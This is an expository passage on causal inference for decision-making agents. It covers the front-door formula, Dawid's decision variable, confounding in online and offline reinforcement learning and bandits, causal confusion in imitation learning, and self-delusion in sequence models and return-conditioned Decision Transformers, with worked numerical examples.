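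Lattimore and Rohde point out that the records determine how often treatment and recovery occur together, but the decision requires the interventional probability. Only the prior connects the two quantities, and the data have no effect on that connection. If an agent believes that x is probably close to the recovery rate among treated patients, the records will change its estimate of x but never test that belief. In a shorter companion paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019), they add that the answer always remains sensitive to the prior unless one makes assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships, although one may still get useful bounds.

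Lattimore and Rohde see it as an advantage that Bayesian methods give answers where the do-calculus gives none. For a planner, this seems only partly right. A planner has to choose an action, and doctors' opinions about whom they tend to treat are useful evidence. But 0.519 looks just as precise as 0.636, and if a program reports only the final probability, its users can't tell that more data would not improve it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a Bayesian can still learn something in such cases, but usually cannot remove all the uncertainty, even with infinite data.

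A hidden confounder does not always make the answer unidentifiable. In the *front-door* case, the treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable that we can observe, and the hidden confounder does not affect that variable directly. Suppose that a prescription helps only by getting a drug into the patient's blood, and that severity, which is again unrecorded, influences who gets a prescription and who recovers but not how the drug gets into the blood. Half of the patients have a prescription. The drug is present in the blood of 90% of them, and of 10% of the others, who got it elsewhere. The recovery rates, which are invented, are as follows:

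| | Drug in blood | No drug in blood |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| No prescription | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Overall, 56% of patients with a prescription recover, compared with 64% of those without, so prescribing looks harmful. The front-door formula corrects this by splitting the effect into two parts that we can estimate separately. Writing w for the presence of the drug in the blood,

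P(y | do(t)) = Σ_w P(w | t) Σ_t′ P(y | t′, w) P(t′)

The inner sum is the effect on recovery of having the drug in the blood. Within each row of the table, patients with and without the drug are equally likely to be severe cases, so we can compare them fairly and then average over the rows. The recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.50 without it. The outer sum uses the unconfounded effect of a prescription on whether the drug is in the blood. Prescribing therefore gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68, and not prescribing gives 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52.

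These figures come from a population in which half of the patients are severe cases, 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones get a prescription, and the drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 0.2. The true benefit of prescribing is thus 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the formula gives this value without data on severity. It does so only because the graph has no arrow from severity to the blood and none from the prescription directly to recovery. Any table of the three recorded variables would fit the graph, so the records cannot confirm that these arrows are absent.

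Lattimore and Rohde's recipe gives the same answer, though less easily. Replacing severity with a hidden variable of unknown complexity gives the model many parameters that the data cannot determine. They therefore eliminate the hidden variable algebraically before applying Bayes' rule, and admit that the resulting expression is distinctly "Pearlian". They also acknowledge that researchers first found the front-door result with the do-calculus, which is complete, meaning that it can derive a formula for every identifiable quantity. An algorithm based on the do-calculus takes a graph and a question, and either returns such a formula or reports that there is none. Lattimore and Rohde only speculate that this algorithm could be adapted to find suitable parameters for a Bayesian model.

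### A variable for who decided

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2020) adds one variable, F, to record how the treatment T came about, instead of using the do-operator or the duplicate graph. F = 1 means that the decision maker gives the treatment, F = 0 that they withhold it, and F = ∅, the "idle" value, that somebody else decided in the usual way. The set decision that Heckerman and Shachter used to define causes by what a choice can change has the same three options. F has no probability distribution, because the decision maker chooses it. According to Dawid, Pearl pioneered such variables in 1993 but seems to have abandoned them soon afterwards.

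The simplest causal assumption is then a statement of conditional independence, Y ⫫ F | T. It says that once we know which treatment a patient received, it makes no difference to the probability of recovery whether the decision maker or somebody else chose it. If this holds, the raw rates of 0.54 and 0.56 are the right ones to use, as in the blood pressure story. The severity story needs a different pair of assumptions:

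- The mix of severe and mild cases is the same whatever the value of F.
- Given the treatment and the severity, recovery is independent of F.

These yield 0.636 and 0.438. An arrow in Dawid's diagrams has no causal meaning beyond the independence statements that the whole graph implies, so critics who find causal arrows obscure can see exactly which assumptions they would have to accept. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that some of Dawid's later proofs treat the F variables for different treatments as independent of one another, which the formal framework does not permit, but it finds that the conclusions still hold.

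Dawid also explains why the records cannot test the assumption. Suppose each patient has an intended treatment, which the doctor selected, and an applied treatment, which the patient actually gets. The assignment is *ignorable* if, for a given applied treatment, the intended one carries no information about recovery. To check this, we would have to compare treated patients whom the doctor meant to treat with treated patients whom the doctor meant to leave untreated. The records contain no patients of the second kind, because every patient got the treatment the doctor intended. The usual solution is to randomise. If a coin decides who gets the treatment, we have good reason to believe that the selection is unrelated to anything that affects recovery, even though the data do not show it.

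The method also assumes that the next patient resembles the recorded ones. In Dawid's example, a trial is restricted to men aged between 25 and 49 with mild headaches, so its results may not apply to a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache. This problem affects all prediction from data, whether or not anyone intervenes. The assumption about F is specific to decisions, and a planner needs it when learning from records of what other agents did.

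Dawid regards causal inference as "assisted decision making". His decision maker, like Heckerman and Shachter's doctor, needs only the probability of recovery under each available treatment. On this view, conditional probabilities and a variable for who chose the treatment are enough to describe the whole problem.

Shpitser's claim that statistical models cannot solve causal problems is therefore false if it means that solving them requires mathematics beyond probability. A second copy of the graph or Dawid's F can fully replace the do-operator as notation, though the do-operator is still more convenient for discovering formulas like the front-door one. All three notations require the assumption that certain probabilities will stay the same when the decision maker takes control of the treatment. Lattimore and Rohde express this by sharing parameters, Dawid by an independence from F, and Pearl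 by leaving the other arrows in place. The hospital can defend the assumption with an experiment or with knowledge of how its doctors chose treatments, but not with the 850 records alone.

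## Reinforcement learning from one's own actions and from others' records

The 850 patient records came from doctors who chose treatments for their own reasons. Most reinforcement-learning agents have better data because they choose their own actions and observe the results. Programs have learned to play video games this way without a causal graph.

A planner of this kind estimates P(next state | state, action) and the average reward of each action in each state, in simple cases just by counting. It then values an action with the *Bellman equation*:

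Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of reaching the next state and following the policy from there, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that a planner that learns *online*, meaning from its own actions, avoids the trouble an evidential agent has with the smoking gene, even though the equation conditions on the action, as Jeffrey's formula does.

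### When conditioning on an action is enough

Let S be everything the agent observes before it acts, A its action, and Y what follows, such as the reward or the next state. Causes come before their effects, so no arrow runs from Y back to S or A. The graph has the same shape as the aspirin graph, with S in place of severity. S influences both A and Y, and A influences Y. Setting the action deletes only the arrow from S to A, and the agent knows S, unlike someone who sees only the dose. So P(y | s, do(a)) = P(y | s, a).

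Most environments also contain things the agent cannot see. Suppose a hidden variable Z influences both S and Y. Then

P(y | s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, a) P(y | s, z, a)

P(y | s, do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | s) P(y | s, z, a)

The two lines differ only in the weights on Z. If the agent's policy has no inputs except S and perhaps a random number for exploration, its action carries no information about Z beyond what S provides, so the weights are equal and the two probabilities are too. A hidden variable can make them differ only if it influences the action by a route the agent doesn't observe.

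Schulte and Poupart prove in general that if the observed variables include all the direct causes of the action, the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal, and so are the values that the Bellman equation computes from them. An online agent should meet this condition because it chooses its actions based on its own observations.

The main example is a hockey player who is healthy with probability ½ and close to the goal with probability ½. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unwell, which also has probability ½. A coach who sees the players' positions but not their health will find that half of all close-range shots go in. If the coach then orders every close player to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will go in, since half of those players are unwell. A player who learns from their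 own experience doesn't have this problem, because they know whether they are healthy, and a healthy player's close-range shots go in half the time whether or not someone ordered them.

The coach's error also affects longer plans. Suppose the coach considers having close players shoot half the time, chosen at random. A team that doesn't shoot has a 50% chance of keeping the puck and facing the same choice again. With the observed scoring rate of ½, the chance V of eventually scoring satisfies V = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ × V, so V = 1/3. With the correct rate of ¼, V is 1/6.

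The result still holds if the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, or learns from its own stored experience. It can also hold for other agents' records, provided the learner sees everything that influenced their choices. Schulte and Poupart cite AlphaGo, which first learned from games between human experts, where the whole board is visible. However, the board does not show how strong a player is. Strong players choose better moves and are also more likely to go on to win, so a learner using these records can overestimate how much a move contributes to winning, even though the rules fix the move's immediate effect on the board.

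A planner that relies on the equality can go wrong in three ways:

- Its model may leave out something that influenced both the action and the outcome. This can happen even with the agent's own data. If a hockey robot uses its memory of an earlier fault when deciding whether to shoot, but its model includes only its position, it will repeat the coach's mistake.
- It may never have taken the action in that state. P(y | s, a) then involves dividing by zero. A player who never shoots when unwell cannot learn from their own record what would happen if they did.
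- Its description of the state may include a consequence of the action, which the agent cannot know when it is deciding.

Exploration solves the second problem. To solve the other two, a designer must know what drives the agent's actions and what those actions affect. This is causal knowledge, but much less than a full causal graph.

A graph can still help an online learner by showing which variables it may ignore, and in some problems researchers have proved that this speeds up learning. A full causal model also lets the agent learn from hindsight. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes, and the team scores a moment later. The player can then infer that the goalkeeper is unwell and that shooting instead of passing would certainly have scored. Before the pass, the player had estimated that chance at ½. An agent cannot draw this inference from conditional probabilities for single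 steps. According to Schulte and Poupart, Sun and colleagues have used such inferences to generate extra training data, and their agents learned good policies faster. The doctor advising a patient did not need these counterfactuals, but an agent that will face the same situation again can use them.

### The casino

The argument for online learning assumes that an agent can see what drives its actions. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a thought experiment about people who cannot see what drives theirs. A *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, is a one-step reinforcement learning problem in which the agent chooses an option, receives a reward, and starts again.

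A casino has two slot machines. Its managers have discovered that a gambler's choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a light is blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Sober gamblers choose machine 2 when the light is blinking and machine 1 when it isn't, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. The machines can detect drunkenness and set their odds accordingly. The table shows the probability of winning.

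| | Sober, light off | Sober, light on | Drunk, light off | Drunk, light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 (usual choice) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (usual choice) |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (usual choice) | 0.20 (usual choice) | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely, so the average chances of winning are

- (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15 for gamblers who follow their inclination
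- (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30 for gamblers whom someone assigns to machine 1, and likewise 0.30 for machine 2
- (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45 for gamblers who always play the machine they didn't intend to play

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Government inspectors recruit gamblers, assign them to machines at random, and find a win rate of exactly 30%. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

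Neither kind of data favours a machine, since both pay 0.15 to those who choose them and 0.30 to those assigned to them. An algorithm that only compares the two machines therefore cannot improve on a coin toss. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that the gambler should stop just before playing, note which machine they were about to choose, and maximise

E[Yₐ | X = x]

where x is the intended machine and Yₐ is the reward from playing machine a. Someone who was about to play machine 1 is either sober with the light off or drunk with the light on. Machine 1 then pays 0.15 on average and machine 2 pays 0.45. For someone about to play machine 2 the figures are reversed, so everyone should switch. In this casino, nobody could do better even if they knew about the drunkenness and the light.

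The rule applies only to the gambler's first inclination. A gambler who treated the decision to switch as a new intention would have a reason to switch back, and could keep switching forever.

Simulations of 1,000 plays each compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best. Average regret, the shortfall in winnings compared with a player who knows the whole situation, was 150.47 for the version that ignored intentions, as expected from losing 0.45 − 0.30 on every play. It was 11.03 for a version that recorded intentions and 0.94 for one that also used data from watching ordinary gamblers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the regret of the version that ignores intentions grows in proportion to the number of plays, so it does not improve with experience.

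In a second casino, gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15%, but when machines are assigned at random the rates are 35% and 37.5%. Observational data therefore favor machine 1, and experimental data favor machine 2. Gamblers again do best by playing the machine they are not drawn to. Those drawn to machine 1 then win 60% of the time and those drawn to machine 2 win 30%, for an average of 45%.

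### Is the remedy causal?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, a referee objected that if the player's intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a *contextual* bandit, in which the agent observes some relevant facts before choosing. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that contextual-bandit algorithms can solve the problem by treating intention as context, and called this "the essence of what we are proposing". They added that their strategy requires no graph.

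So ordinary conditioning is enough to play well, provided the agent conditions on the right thing. The difference between 11.03 and 0.94 is not evidence against this, because only the better version used the data from ordinary gamblers. The referee made the same complaint.

Causal reasoning also gives a reason to record intentions, because the discrepancy between 0.15 and 0.30 is a sign that something unseen affects both the choice and the outcome. It justifies combining the two sources of data as well. To use the records of ordinary gamblers, one must assume that a person who chooses machine 1 has the same chance of winning as a person with the same inclination whom an experimenter assigns to machine 1. This causal assumption, which Pearl calls *consistency*, is plausible for slot machines.

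With this assumption, one can calculate the value of switching without recording anyone's intentions. Half of the gamblers are drawn to machine 2, and they win on it with probability 0.15. When inspectors assign everyone to machine 2, the average win rate is 0.30. If y is the win rate on machine 2 of those drawn to machine 1, then 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × y, so y = 0.45. With three machines, the corresponding equation has two unknowns, so someone has to ask gamblers which machine they intend to play before reassigning them.

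The casino example is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's theorem. If an algorithm picks the machine without using the gambler's inclination, P(win | machine) and P(win | do(machine)) are both 0.30, as the theorem requires. The algorithm performs badly because it ignores a useful observation. A gambler who acts on impulse differs because the causes of the action are hidden from the gambler. Schulte and Poupart think hidden causes are unlikely in a computer program, whose interface defines its inputs. That seems right for a program that logs every input to its policy, but the designer has to make sure that the model has access to the log.

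A practical objection is that acting against a patient's or doctor's inclination would often be impossible or unethical. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) replaces the gamblers with rich patients, who are healthier and always take a treatment, and poor patients, who take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The paper suggests learning from whether patients comply with a recommendation, which provides some information about the hidden differences between them.

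### Learning from other people's records

In *offline* learning, an agent learns from records of what others did and cannot try actions itself. The hockey coach was in this position, as was the colour-blind person with someone else's records of the two buttons. Schulte and Poupart also describe a car that learns from drone footage, which shows where every vehicle is but not the tail lights the human drivers were reacting to.

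Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) show in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* how badly data from watching another agent can mislead a learner when there are many steps. Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. In the observed data, either action in either state appears to be worth 9. In an experiment, an action that matches the state is worth 8.2, and the other action is worth 7.56 if the agent chooses well from then on. These figures imply that matching the state earns 0.82 per step and not matching it earns 0.18.

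A planner that has only the observational data has no reason to prefer either action. It might adopt the policy that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee derive from those data, which is to always choose the action opposite to the state. That policy would earn a total of 1.8, compared with a best possible total of 8.2.

Both sets of data have the *Markov property*, meaning that the future depends on the past only through the current state and action. Reinforcement learning usually assumes this property, but a planner cannot use it to check for confounding. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that for any environment of this kind, there is another that would produce the same observed transitions and rewards but respond differently to interventions. The agent therefore cannot tell from its records, however many it has, which environment it is in.

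They conclude that causal knowledge is indispensable for learning a good policy, but their notion of causal knowledge includes knowing whether the data came from watching or from acting. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with Schulte and Poupart's view. An online agent has that knowledge because it chose the actions itself, and it needs no graph, while an offline agent needs further assumptions.

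The usual assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders. This is hard to justify unless somebody randomised the actions, but a weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Suppose something hidden affects both a patient's temperature and the doctor's choice of treatment, but affects recovery only through temperature. We can then safely compare treatments among patients with the same temperature. The *sequential backdoor condition* extends this idea to a series of actions. At each step, the observed history must block every non-causal connection between the action and the later reward. One can check this on a causal graph, but one must first obtain the graph. If the condition fails, other methods such as the front-door formula may still work.

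### When the records provide only a range

Offline records can be useful even if they give only a range for the effect of an action, as the hospital's records did without data on severity. Suppose that gamblers at another casino choose machine A for 90% of their plays and win 20% of those, and choose machine B for the rest and win half. By the same reasoning as for the hospital, the win rate if everyone had to play A is between 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. For B, the range is 0.05 to 0.95.

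Ranges of this simple type always overlap, so they cannot show which option is best by themselves, but they can greatly reduce how much an agent needs to experiment. A common exploration strategy is optimism, which means judging each option by the highest value it might still have. An optimistic agent would start with B. If B won 45% of the time, the agent would never have to try A, whose win rate cannot exceed 28%. If B won only 10% of the time, the agent would soon move on to A.

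Schulte and Poupart describe an algorithm by Zhang and Bareinboim that uses ranges for rewards and transitions in this way. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee call the general task *causal offline-to-online learning* and apply it to bandits and to sequences of medical treatments. The aim is to run fewer experiments without trusting confounded records too much. An agent that treated the observed rates of 0.20 and 0.50 as results of its own experiments might become confident in B before trying it.

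This approach suits a planner whose mistakes have serious consequences, but it still requires some experiments. A planner that cannot run any may know only a range for an action's effect, and it must then choose using a prior or plan for the worst case.

### The driver who waits for the brake light

An agent can also make a causal mistake when it sees everything the demonstrator saw. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described what they called *causal confusion* in imitation learning. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert rather than to maximise reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action from the state.

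Schulte and Poupart illustrate the problem with the example of a car whose brake light is visible to the program. If each frame of the recording covers enough time, the driver's braking and the resulting light appear in the same frame. The probability that the driver is braking is then close to 1 when the light is on and close to 0 when it is off. A program that copies these probabilities will brake only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only if the program brakes. It therefore doesn't brake for the car in front and crashes, even though it predicted the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly.

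The program has treated an effect of braking as a reason to brake, and no hidden confounder is involved. One remedy is to remove effects of the action from the program's inputs. Another, which Schulte and Poupart suggest for future research, is to copy what the driver would do if somebody set the state from outside. If drivers brake in 5% of frames, then P(brake | do(light on)) is also 0.05, because switching on the light by hand gives nobody a reason to brake. The program would then learn to ignore the light and respond to traffic.

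Both remedies require knowing that the light is an effect of braking. A recording with finer time steps could help, since it would show the pedal moving before the light came on. More recordings of the same type would only make the program more confident in its mistake.

A planner trained on this footage would have a related problem. It has to decide whether to brake while the light is off, but the recording shows almost no braking with the light off, so the planner has hardly any data on what braking would do.

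### Adding random actions to demonstrations

Demonstrators' records become much more informative if they sometimes act at random. Suppose that each time a hockey player is close to the goal, there is a probability σ that a coin toss decides whether they shoot. Otherwise they shoot only if healthy, as before. A coach who still cannot see the players' health will find that a fraction ½ − σ/4 of the shots go in. This is ½ when σ is 0 and falls to the correct figure of ¼ only when σ is 1. At σ = 0.2 it is 0.45, which is far too high. But if the records show which shots the coin decided, the coach can look at those alone, and a quarter of them will go in for any σ above zero.

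Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studies a case in which the records do not need such labels. Several agents cooperate, and each has intentions that the learner cannot see. A model of traffic might learn that cars move because the neighbouring car moves, when in fact they are all responding to a green light. Ghosh assumes that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, which the learner does see. For agent i, with the other agents' actions written as b and the history as h, the effect of an action is then

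P(s′ | do(aᵢ), h) = Σ_b P(s′ | aᵢ, b, h) P(b | h)

Expert demonstrations may still lack the data this formula needs. If two experts always move together, there are no records of one moving while the other stays still. Ghosh therefore has each agent follow the expert policy with probability 1 − σ and act at random with probability σ. Any σ above zero eventually produces every combination of actions, and a larger σ produces the rare ones sooner.

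Ghosh tested this in three simulated tasks: opening two doors in the right order, steering several agents to their goals without collisions, and letting two agents pass each other in a narrow corridor. The models had to predict what would happen under an adversarial policy very unlike the demonstrations. In all three tasks, the models' prediction errors fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of 100 in the steering task.

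Some of the models used a causal graph that an algorithm had inferred from the demonstrations, and one used no graph. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs tended to make better predictions (rank correlation 0.62). However, σ was a confounder in this experiment, because a higher σ improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh compared models with the same σ, the correlation disappeared. The model without a graph did as well as the main graph-based model trained on the same data.

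This is good evidence that how the data were produced can matter more to a planner than whether its model contains a graph. However, when agents could see only part of a stretched version of the two-door task, the graph-based model had about half the error of the one without a graph. Deliberately corrupting the graph increased errors in every group of environments, so a wrong graph could be worse than none.

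Randomisation also did not prepare the models for new surroundings. When Ghosh rearranged the layout, the typical error was 1.9 times the error on the original layout for models trained with σ = 0.01, and 5.3 times for those trained with σ = 0.99. Random actions show what would happen if the agents behaved differently in the same place, but these models were tested on movements in places missing from their training data.

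In the narrow corridor, random actions can disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn from. Ghosh advises against using them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety system. A human driver could not reasonably brake at random on a motorway to provide better training data, so offline planners will often have to learn from demonstrations that lack the most informative actions.

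## The prize-or-frog problem: sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A program that imitates experts can also be misled by its own output. A *sequence model* learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. If the sequences record an expert's actions and their results, the model can predict what the expert would do next. Engineers can turn the model into an agent by having it carry out its predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such an agent may treat its own actions as evidence about facts it cannot see, an error they call self-delusion.

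In the prize-or-frog problem, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box opened. In the records every opened box contains a prize, so P(prize | a) = 1, just as both buttons seemed always to open the door in the records of someone who could see the light. This is a correct prediction about the expert. When the model has to choose for itself, it predicts each box with probability ½ and in effect tosses a coin. Suppose the coin selects box 1. If the model conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, then

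P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and it is certain of the prize, as it would have been with box 2. But the coin had no connection with the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from θ to a, which gives

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

When the box is open, the model can also use the outcome o. The two ways of updating are then

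P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depended on the hidden fact. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chooses and not when the model does. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the first formula gives zero for both values of θ, because the model has seen something it considered impossible. The second correctly puts the prize in box 2.

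This error is more basic than the one causal theorists think evidential theorists make about the smoking gene. Smokers may belong to the population in which the gene affects smoking, so their choice may really be evidence about whether they have the gene. The model's coin toss is not evidence about the prize under any decision theory, and an evidential theorist who knew how the model chose would also put its chance of success at ½.

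The records alone cannot show that ½ is right. They would look the same if someone had waited for the expert to choose a box and then put the prize in it, but in that case choosing a box would guarantee the prize. Using do(a) correctly therefore requires knowing that the prize was placed before the choice. If the model can observe θ before it chooses, the problem disappears because conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, as Schulte and Poupart's theorem implies.

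### Many steps and Thompson sampling

A model that makes this error can reinforce its own guesses over several steps. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which arm is best chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best. Suppose it chooses arm 3 first and wins nothing.

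| Probability that arm 3 is best | Own choice as evidence | Own choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After arm 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, the model is more confident in arm 3 after a failure than it was at the start. Choosing an arm multiplies its odds against any other arm by six, and a failure only divides them by three, so the odds still double. Even an arm that always failed would look better each time the model chose it.

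Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for twenty rounds each time. Two of the three runs that treated past choices as evidence settled mainly on a wrong arm. One chose arm 3 in all but one round, though that arm gave a reward only five times. All three runs that treated past choices as interventions tried several arms and then mostly chose the best one.

In general, the model should draw its next action from

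P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

so that past observations count as evidence and past actions do not. The actions still matter for interpreting the observations, since a payout says nothing about the arms unless one knows which arm produced it.

The agent can sample from this distribution simply by drawing a value of θ according to its current probability and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. If the expert always takes the best action, this is Thompson sampling, the algorithm used in the casino simulations. Here it follows from imitating an expert and treating one's own actions as interventions, though researchers often present it as a practical rule for exploring. The agent explores because it is unsure what the expert knew, and it explores less as the outcomes reduce that uncertainty.

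The derivation guarantees that the model imitates the expert, but not that it performs as well as possible. Even a model that has identified the best arm should choose it only 60% of the time, as the expert does. It will then win 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the time, whereas always choosing the best arm would win 75% of the time.

The same problem arises when a language model continues a text that it partly wrote. The hidden fact might be what a human author knew or intended. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to guess who wrote a research paper and answers "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason, so in human text the name is good evidence. If the model treats its own guess as equally good evidence, it will continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author. Ortega and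 colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

### Actions without probabilities

Engineers who design controllers have long avoided this error without drawing causal graphs. As Ortega and colleagues point out, control theory and reinforcement learning usually treat the agent as something outside the probability model. An action is not a random variable but an index that picks out one distribution from a family. Instead of a joint distribution over actions and outcomes, the designer specifies one distribution over outcomes for each action:

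P₁(prize) = ½ and P₂(prize) = ½

"Conditioning" on opening box 1 then just means looking up P₁. Actions have no probabilities, so there is no P(a | θ), and the agent's choice can't change its probability for θ. Savage's acts also have no probabilities, and neither does Dawid's variable for who decided on a treatment.

This is the clearest way to plan interventions without a causal graph. If the family of distributions is right, the planner can use ordinary probability to compare its actions, without a do-operator. But writing the problem this way doesn't guarantee that the family is right. A designer who estimated P₁ and P₂ from the expert's records would set both to 1 and reproduce the original mistake. The designer has to get these numbers from the agent's own trials, randomised data, or knowledge of how the boxes were filled.

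The method also discards P(a | θ), which a robot needs when it watches an expert open box 1 and should conclude that the prize is there. One solution is to give the expert's actions probabilities and use the robot's own actions only as indices. Ortega and colleagues similarly recommend treating a symbol as two different symbols, depending on whether the model observes it or produces it. A history of three binary symbols then has 4³ = 64 possible forms instead of 2³ = 8. An agent whose actions have no probabilities also cannot use its model to predict its own behaviour, which matters when others are trying to predict it.

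Game theory offers a third notation. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, describes an agent's experience as a game against the world, in which the world can make moves the agent doesn't see. Positions that differ only in a hidden move look the same to the agent, so its choice can't depend on that move. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern represented games this way in 1944, long before Pearl's do-operator. The game tree contains no causal arrows, but drawing it still requires knowing the order of the moves and which ones each player can see.

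### Asking a model for success

Another way to plan with a sequence model is to give it the desired result in advance. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from sequences that include the *return*, the total reward still to come. The user enters a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with it. It samples from P(a | state, return), which describes what agents who got that return had done, and this can differ from what an agent should do to get it.

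Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the difference with a game that has three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. The training data come from a player who chooses at random. Among the episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third the gamble, because the safe action pays 1 twice as often. A model that is asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

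⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 for certain. More data won't help, since the model predicts the successful episodes perfectly. The episodes in which the gamble lost are simply not among them.

Ortega and colleagues regard this as another form of self-delusion. The user chose the return, so it carries no information about hidden facts, but the model treats it as evidence that the gamble will succeed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, equates this error with the optimism of "control as inference", an approach that plans by assuming success and inferring which actions led to it.

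Paster and colleagues prove that a model conditioned on a goal that occurs in the data will always achieve it if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the probabilities of how the environment responded to the actions. Deterministic environments meet this condition because chance plays no part in them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding the best policy this way requires nearly deterministic dynamics, data that cover expert behaviour, and a unique best action for each return. Planning with the Bellman equation requires weaker assumptions.

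One remedy is to condition the model on an average return instead of the return from a single episode. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, trains a neural network to sort the recorded episodes into groups, and penalises it if an episode's group helps to predict the outcomes of chance events. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the gambling game, a group might contain all the episodes with the same action. Only the safe group averages 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 always plays safe.

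ESPER achieved the full return of 1 in this game, while ordinary return conditioning achieved at most −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time, a conventional method that estimates the value of each action won 70%, and return conditioning won 57%. Using all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning. Another remedy, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, replaces the observed return with a learned estimate of an action's value.

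Conditioning on success can improve a model's decisions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies the common practice of training a model to imitate only the successful attempts at a task. Imitation copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Even so, Russo proves that if the training is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the one that produced the attempts. The gambling game fits this result, since the random player gets a return of 1 in half of all episodes and the conditioned model gets it in five-sixths.

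Sometimes the improvement is tiny. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the original policy chooses between them at random. Conditioning on success changes the choice probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the gain from always choosing the better arm.

The guarantee requires the recorded actions to depend only on the recorded state, but an expert with hidden knowledge also acts on that knowledge. In the prize-or-frog records, the expert finds the prize in every episode, so conditioning on success changes nothing, and the imitator still finds it only half the time.

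Russo also warns that defining success as any return above a threshold can work against the real objective. If the only action that ever clears a high threshold is a gamble that usually loses heavily, the model will always gamble.

### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' solution to self-delusion is to change the training. The model interacts with a task while an expert who knows the hidden fact looks on, and it receives two kinds of error signal:

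- When the model has predicted an observation, the training compares the prediction with what happened. This is the *factual* signal.
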